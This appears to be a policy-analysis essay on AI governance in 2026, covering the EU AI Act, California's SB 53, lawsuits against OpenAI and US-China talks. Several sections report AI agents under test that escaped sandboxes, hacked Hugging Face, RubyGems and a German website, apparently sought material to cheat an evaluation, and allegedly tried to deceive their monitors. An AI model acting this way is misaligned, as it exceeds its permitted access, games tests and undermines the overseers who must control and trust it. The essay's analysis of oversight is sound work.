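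When Anthropic revised its policy, it no longer wanted to pause alone while a competitor was close behind or ahead. If that competitor is also Californian, the state has authority over both companies and could require both to pause. New York's original bill would have applied a common rule to dangerous releases, but legislators removed that rule. For much of the frontier, the obstacle is therefore legislators' reluctance to impose such requirements, and a treaty would face the same obstacle.

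The argument is stronger when applied to Chinese developers, but how much stronger depends on how far behind they are and how much time the rules take. A month of extra testing could decide who is first if American companies lead by a few weeks, but not if they lead by a year. The current state laws mostly require companies to write, publish and report, which should take little time away from development. Some duties may even protect a lead, since securing model weights makes them harder for a foreign rival to steal. A mandatory pause could erode a lead more, and only an agreement that included China could apply one to every serious competitor.

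People who want fewer rules and people who want a treaty therefore both infer too much from this claim. It is a good reason to keep putting some effort into diplomacy, but it does not show that rules covering most of the leading companies are pointless, because an accident or theft at one of those companies could be disastrous whoever is ahead.

### Which claims survive

Of the four objections, the one about cost is the weakest against the US state laws. It is stronger for companies that must also comply with EU rules, but their extra work includes outside testing that no state requires. The objection that companies write their own plans applies almost fully to the state laws and partly to the Code, because even in Europe the company proposes how much risk is acceptable. The objection about fines applies to the state laws, but it applies to the EU only if the Commission is unwilling to use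 its powers. Regional rules cannot control a worldwide race, but they can reduce the danger from most of the leading companies.

The two objections that hold against the states compound each other, because a company can weaken its promises without penalty and risks only a small fine if it breaks the ones that remain. In the earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, one more person working on state laws was worth 0.0096, assuming 40% of developers complied. If small fines cut compliance to 10% and weak plans halved its benefit, the value would fall to 0.0012. That is still more than twice the 0.00045 for summit diplomacy, where companies also write their own plans and face no fines.

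The objections have more effect on the ranking of Brussels and the states, which had been too close to call. If the benefit of complying with EU rules were also halved but compliance stayed at 50%, work in Brussels would be worth 0.0035, nearly three times as much as work on state laws. Another copy of SB 53 would add little, so people who keep working on state laws would do more good by securing audits that start sooner, or a minimum standard that a company cannot remove from its own plan.

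## August to December 2026: the first attempts at enforcement

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. These incidents gave regulators their first real occasion to use the AI Act and SB 53 against frontier developers, but neither law fitted the facts well. Some of the models were not yet on sale, which raised doubts about whether the AI Act applied, and no one suffered physical harm, which made SB 53 harder to apply.

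The most serious incident happened in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents escaped from the isolated test environment and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In May, OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm this, and that the agents did harmless tasks and fetched public information.

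Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet. The company later conceded that it could have responded sooner to early signals. The AI Act's duties and SB 53 were both in force during the testing, but the Commission could not enforce the Act until three weeks after the attack.

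### The first requests from Brussels

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, sending model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers.

Some of the requests concerned severe risks. The office asked how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the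 office. The New Indian Express reports the Commission's total as over 30 requests, so most of them were probably about training data and copyright, which have little to do with severe risk.

The questions about outside testing mattered most to safety contributors. Google and other companies had tried to remove the outside testing requirement from the Code, and a year later officials were asking developers how they met it.

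The letters' legal force is less clear. EU law distinguishes two kinds of request when the office investigates an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. A company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq, however, describes requests to model providers as binding and says a company that ignores one can face the Act's full 3% fine. (Some press reports give the maximum as 7%, but that applies to prohibited uses of AI.) On either reading, a company that replies must do so truthfully, and the office can go on to evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate.

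Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the requests had already made providers hand over information, but he gave no details. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, called the requests a necessary first step but said they could not enforce the Act on their own. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel makes up for a little of what the Code lost during drafting, but it does not by itself protect an employee in San Francisco from being fired.

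### One incident reported, two not

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. It did not report the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also did not report a third incident, in which its agents took over a German website and used it as a message board.

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Soares treats the missing RubyGems report as required. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI may have had nothing to report if its own account of RubyGems is right, but it probably did if the researchers are right. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, because it reported only the worst of the three incidents.

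The earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, assumed that half of developers would comply with EU rules. If all three incidents were serious enough to report, OpenAI complied a third of the time, and one more person's work on EU rules would be worth about 0.0047 instead of 0.007. If only the Hugging Face attack was serious enough, OpenAI complied fully, though timing would also matter. Three incidents at one company are too few to justify changing the estimate much.

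Outsiders revealed both unreported incidents. Independent researchers exposed the one at RubyGems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the one involving the German website. A duty to report achieves little if the company decides which incidents are serious and nobody else checks. Paying investigators who can trace agents' activity in public systems might therefore improve compliance more than submitting further comments on the Code.

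### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission says that it does. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Regnier gave the news agency AFP a narrower answer, saying that the law can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. The two statements are compatible, since the first describes when the duties apply and the second when officials would act, but officials who wait for a loss of control will be too late to prevent it.

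Four members of the European Parliament disagree with the Commission, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and so leave Europeans unprotected. Their wording is close to Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market. They also blame the EU's decision to drop planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold a provider responsible for harm.

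Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the difficulty to the AI Act's design as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A model under test has not reached that moment, but it can still break into a real company's systems. Gori says that using the AI Office's powers in such a case raises "complex interpretive questions" on which experts have not agreed, but does not claim that the Office is powerless.

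Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting a model's sale one of the strongest tools in the Act, but says a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem, or shut the model down and now uses another. He would prefer officials to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the commitments they made by signing the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He says officials could also specify the measures they expect, which might include cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the problem.

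Pandit's suggestion is the most practical one for companies that signed the Code, but it does not fully answer the MEPs. The Code describes how to meet the Act's duties and cannot extend them. If the Act does not cover a test, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking the Code when running it. Meta, which did not sign, could argue even more easily that its tests are not the Commission's concern.

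The facts of 2026 help the Commission somewhat. According to Metz and Stone, the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model that carried out most of it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also reports that only one of the two models was unreleased. The Commission could therefore start with the model already on sale, if OpenAI offered it in Europe. OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, which suggests it thought the Act might apply, although it may simply have been cautious. The German website is the clearest case of an effect inside the EU, but OpenAI did not report it.

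Even a clear ruling for the Commission would not settle who has to pay for the damage. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. A developer whose agents escaped could make the same argument, and a court would then have to decide whether good intentions are enough or the developer should have done more to contain the agents. Pandit adds that once a developer has sold a model to another business, nobody knows which of them is responsible if the model hacks a website.

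The dispute matters for severe risks because, if the MEPs are right, a developer can run its most dangerous model behind weak safeguards for months without breaking the Act, provided it improves them before release. People who worked on the Code could do little about this in 2025, because the limit, if there is one, lies in the Act itself. They can do more now by pressing the Commission to publish its interpretation in detail, so that companies must accept it or challenge it in court.

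### Staff and political will

The AI Office had around 125 staff in October 2026, not all of whom worked on frontier models, because the office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI told Californian investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, so fully reviewing one company's incidents could occupy much of the office. Benifei said the staffing was nowhere near enough, and Pandit said the office needed far more people and technical expertise.

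An EU official, speaking anonymously to AFP, admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Earlier fines on American technology firms had angered Washington. The official also admitted that Europe could have to wait for access to the newest models, as it had for Mythos. An anonymous remark by one official is weak evidence of policy, but if companies believe it, the threat of European fines will deter them much less.

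By mid-October the office had gone beyond letters and was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No fine, withdrawal or finding of breach had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers and a disputed legal basis, so the lack of a decision is weak evidence of whether one will come.

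### Why SB 53 did not apply

SB 53 covers companies that have begun to train a model above its threshold, so California did not have the EU's problem with unreleased models. The difficulty was the law's list of reportable incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. According to the article, SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one involving the German website.

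SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments narrowed several types of incident to those that cause actual harm. Those amendments probably made the bill easier to pass. Less than a year after the law took effect, its reporting rules did not apply to a loss of control that had not yet hurt anyone, which is the sort of event a state would most want to hear about early.

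The clause on models that deceive their developers might have fitted better, because it does not require an injury. In his later lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's models had tried to deceive the systems that monitored them. The state might have argued that this met the definition, but it would also have had to prove a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

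Developers may have reported other incidents under SB 53, but outsiders cannot tell. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

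The proposal would close the most obvious gap, but it is narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face incident, but not the RubyGems one if OpenAI's agents only fetched public information, as the company says. It might also not cover the takeover of a website to exchange messages, which may not have exposed anything confidential. These last two are the incidents OpenAI did not report to Brussels. Contributors who want to amend SB 53 could accept OpenAI's support for covering models in testing while asking for a wider definition of an incident.

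Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Senator Wiener thinks the mistake was choosing this narrower law over SB 1047. In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies for a voluntary safety pact, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said the pact should not replace legislation, but they felt they needed a voluntary promise in addition to their three binding laws.

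Ziosi says one of California's main tasks in carrying out SB 53 is to improve the reporting of serious incidents. Michael Chen, a member of the study's writing group, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Experts from outside the companies can therefore help directly with enforcement, and a small state office may benefit more from one such recruit than a large policy group would.

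### The earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of an SB 53 breach came in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

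OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged from substitute tests that this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

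The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over the model had become public by early December. SB 53 was written for cases like this, in which a release may have broken a company's published promise. The dispute depended on what the company had meant by its own words, which illustrates the objection that developers write the rules they have to follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said SB 53 set a very low floor. If ambiguity is a successful defence even against such a low standard, other companies will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

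Enforcing SB 53 in February would not necessarily have prevented the attack in July, because the complaint concerned a released model and the attack came from different models in a test. An investigation might still have made OpenAI examine its safeguards against misbehaving models several months earlier.

### California sues under older laws

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September. He said he was watching whether the industry obeyed state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Under a 2025 agreement, he had also allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for binding commitments on security, including an internal committee to review each model.

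*Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. In his press release, the California Department of Justice said developers were legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models, both during testing and after release. The general laws Bonta was using apply whether or not a product is on the market, so the question that divides experts in Brussels did not arise.

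On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes a 31-page complaint, and IBTimes UK identifies two claims in it. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about safety and let agents enter other organisations' systems, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

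Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. The complaint also covers a June incident in which agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and others in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

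OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found in their own models. The company says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It denies obstructing the investigation, and told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

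Pusateri has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar incidents and California has not sued them over these. That is a reason to investigate them too, but the charge that OpenAI misled the public depends on OpenAI's own statements.

### What general law can do that SB 53 cannot

Published accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, which fits the state's view that the attack fell below the law's threshold. A court can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could in principle still play a part, but nothing reported so far suggests that Bonta is relying on it. The older laws offer him some advantages:

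| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control with no injuries | Generally not a reportable incident | Covered if unfair, unlawful or a public nuisance |
| Misleading statements about safety | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable | Covered by the ban on fraudulent practices |
| Maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | $2,500 for each defendant |
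| Court order to change testing | Not provided | Available |
| Surrender of profits | Not provided | Requested by the state |

The penalties are small. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, would owe $400,000 between them. The state would need to prove 200 violations against both to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. A court might count misleading statements separately and arrive at a much larger number, but money is unlikely to be the main consequence for a company of OpenAI's size.

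A court order would matter more, because it would impose a duty on how a developer tests its models, which legislators had not managed to do in SB 53. California wants the court to require OpenAI to monitor its agents and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order such safeguards, and that the pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of the incident. Myrow adds that a settlement might keep that account private.

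General law also has serious limits. It sets no testing standards in advance, so a developer learns what it should have done only after a judge has considered the damage. Court cases are slow, and an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, although they might take notice. A judge also has to work out what safe testing requires with help from each side's experts, whereas many specialists spent ten months working that out for the Code.

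Other states have used similar laws without any frontier statute. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI under its law on deceptive and unfair practices and under common law, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence, product liability and, as in California, public nuisance. Florida wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The other states' suits concern harm to ChatGPT users, so California's is the important one for severe risks.

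This weakens the case for the effort that went into SB 53. Bonta could have brought the same two claims without the law, so its supporters cannot credit their work for his suit. They can mainly claim to have created a framework for later amendments, which is more useful now that OpenAI wants the law to cover models in testing. They could also argue that without a frontier law, an attorney general would have paid less attention to AI companies, but Florida's example counts against that.

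General laws might also survive federal preemption better than SB 53. The White House's March 2026 framework would have let states keep prosecuting fraud, so the claim that OpenAI misled the public would probably survive. The nuisance claim would be more likely to be preempted, because an order about how OpenAI tests its models looks a lot like regulation of AI development.

Federal and other state authorities were also slower or less specific. The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years. Fifteen other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to Myrow. In August the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of states was seeking answers from the company. California had an advantage because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

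### Did legal duties change what developers do?

After July, OpenAI introduced more isolated sandboxes, restricted agents' internet access, tightened control of model weights and increased monitoring. It presented these measures as a response to the attack, which it called a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training during the year. Neither company is known to have credited the AI Act, the Code or SB 53 with any of these decisions.

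A company has good reasons not to say that the law made it act. If OpenAI announced that the AI Act required better sandboxes, it would come close to admitting that its old ones were illegal, and lawyers in several states would quote it. The lack of such a statement is therefore only weak evidence that legal duties had no influence.

OpenAI knew in late May, when the AI Act's duties and SB 53 both applied, that its models were reaching the internet, but it did not respond strongly enough to prevent the attack. It made its main changes after the attack had become public. The Commission's enforcement powers also began that August, so either could have prompted the changes, but a company whose agents had just broken into another firm would very likely have improved its safeguards without any regulator. Neither law can therefore be shown to have constrained how OpenAI tested its models.

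The new safeguards were also incomplete. On 20 September an agent escaped from its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Bonta's complaint. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until staff intervened. By then the Commission had its powers and California had opened its investigation. Legal pressure may have encouraged OpenAI to improve its safeguards, but it did not ensure that they worked.

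Legal pressure had a clearer effect on what developers disclosed. OpenAI notified Brussels of the Hugging Face attack, as the AI Act requires for serious incidents. In mid-September, after the Commission warned developers to take reporting seriously and Bonta opened his investigation, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed more cases. Independent researchers had exposed the RubyGems incident days before, so embarrassment probably contributed too.

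The best evidence is the gap between the incidents OpenAI had made public and those it had admitted to Bonta's office. If Bonta's figures are right, he used his power as attorney general to demand answers and learned of more than 50 losses of control that OpenAI had not disclosed to the public. The Seoul commitments gave no official that power. However, he obtained the number under general state law, and he still says OpenAI has not explained most of those incidents.

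## 2026: what became of international talks

The AI summits continued after Paris but covered safety even less. In the autumn of 2026, after agents from OpenAI and other developers had broken into outside systems, heads of government again discussed severe risks with one another. People who had chosen to work on safety in Brussels or the US state capitals could therefore have missed an opportunity, depending on what those talks could achieve and whether more people would have helped.

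### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's New Delhi Declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, energy, science and access to computing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

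The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to addressing severe risks. In it, the signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can use. They did not mention the Seoul commitments or ask companies to report on them.

The official list has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 the day after the summit closed, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. China and Russia signed, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

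The American signature is easy to understand because a text endorsing voluntary, industry-led measures places no obligations on Washington. Britain's is more surprising, because it had complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, and the New Delhi text is no clearer. The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 in New Delhi, while the content on severe risks disappeared. A few more safety specialists in New Delhi might have secured a sentence on those risks, but it would have changed little in a text like this.

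The EU Code had its own session at the summit on 20 February. According to the transcript on Digital Watch, the moderator recommended the Code's safety provisions as standards that other countries could probably "sign up to". Only companies can sign the Code, so a country would have to copy it into its own law or urge its developers to join.

Two speakers at that session explained what the Code could not do. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament, said that military AI and loss of control needed further cooperation between countries. He thought public institutions would have to lead, since this was not the role of business. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI governance, pointed out that company leaders said they wanted to take more safety steps but felt unable to because of competitive and geopolitical pressure. He wanted governments to make it possible for developers, including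 Chinese ones, to coordinate and "potentially even to slow down before critical points".

Ó hÉigeartaigh said this seven months before the heads of leading American companies called for a slowdown themselves. So some people working on safety had stayed in diplomacy and brought a relevant idea to the summit, but the governments there did not take it up.

### Évian, Geneva and Shanghai

Three other international meetings dealt with AI that summer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all three. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to the G7 summit at Évian. The leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but their commitments on AI mainly concerned children. Their texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers,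 which had been updated only a month earlier.

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 member states, and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In its first report, the panel told governments that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence, so governments left Geneva with no proposal to negotiate over.

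The preparations for Geneva suggest that a shortage of safety advocates was not the main problem. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) first; most other groups put safety first. The US government sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It put more diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of growth.

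Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, Tanner and colleagues held a private discussion of the summer's events. Some participants thought the UN dialogue had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would follow. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term.

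China, meanwhile, has begun building its own institution. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based there. A Chinese government research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. People working on AI safety who want to influence Chinese developers may find these bodies more useful than another large summit, although nothing agreed so far limits what developers may do.

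### The companies call for a slower pace

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

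Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the call four days later in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also promised to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and security. She described the AI Act as the basis for Europe's claim to lead international work on the problem.

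The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for six weeks by then, but von der Leyen offered to discuss what companies were already willing to do. This made sense for a slowdown because the Act has no rule on how fast a company may develop its models, though this approach also left the decision to the companies.

The UN Security Council received a briefing on AI on 23 September, which did not oblige any government to act. On 29 September, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it.

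The next summit called international took place in Dublin on 14 October, under the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* (2026) sets out a programme concentrated on adoption, infrastructure and economic opportunity, but company executives also raised safety. Diario Extra's *Cumbre de IA* reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted mandatory "emergency brakes" for AI in critical infrastructure and a legal duty to report incidents caused by agents. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a flexible international body to set standards in proportion to risk.

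These proposals are useful, but the executives who made them have a stake in how strict the result is. Hassabis wanted a body that would not hold back innovation, and Google had opposed mandatory outside testing while the EU's experts were drafting the Code. If only companies bring proposals to an international meeting, governments will start from terms that suit companies.

EU leaders returned to the subject at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Investment and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers took up much of the agenda, but the leaders also discussed safeguards for advanced systems with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said the EU's experience with the AI Act would let it help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων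 AI* (2026). The leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

The most important diplomatic result of the year came from a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, rather than from an AI summit or the UN. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would be held by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China confirmed both parts of the agreement, and its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

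Trade officials did much of the preparation. The United States and China held talks on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the communication channel for AI incidents his main concern in the preparatory meetings, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). But the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

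In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree when an incident is serious enough to tell the other country, and they probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggests these people could work in existing safety institutions.

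The threshold is the hardest part. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it crossed the border, but Chan's might not. California had the same problem with SB 53. If the two governments choose the threshold Chan expects, they will hear about an escaped agent only after it has done serious damage.

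On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US has some experience to offer, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has made agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models. The centre is the former American safety institute, so the earlier diplomacy left something negotiators could use.

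A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi wanted to keep AI "under human control".

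This would be a valuable commitment if both governments put it into their military procedures, but Bessent's description doesn't define a major action or explain how either side could check the other's compliance. It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange due by November as a separate session. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel should be settled within days.

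Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He accepts a warning system but rejects outside limits on what American companies may build. VOA quoted Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, telling a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

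### Which goals need other governments

Much of what safety contributors want does not depend on Trump and Xi. The EU or a US state can regulate the companies within its reach, even if other governments do nothing:

| Goal | Who would have to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, outside testing and secure model weights | The EU, Congress or a state | The EU and California have rules, but only the EU normally expects outside testing |
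| Incident reports to a regulator | The EU, Congress or a state | The EU and California require them, with large gaps |
| A slower pace among American developers | Congress, or California for companies based there | Company leaders have called for it, but no law requires it |
| Warnings about incidents that cross borders | At least two governments | The US and China have agreed on a channel in principle |
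| A slower pace that includes Chinese developers | The US and China | No agreement |
| Checks that another country is keeping to a limit | The countries that accept the limit | The EU has promised joint work on verification with Canada and Britain |

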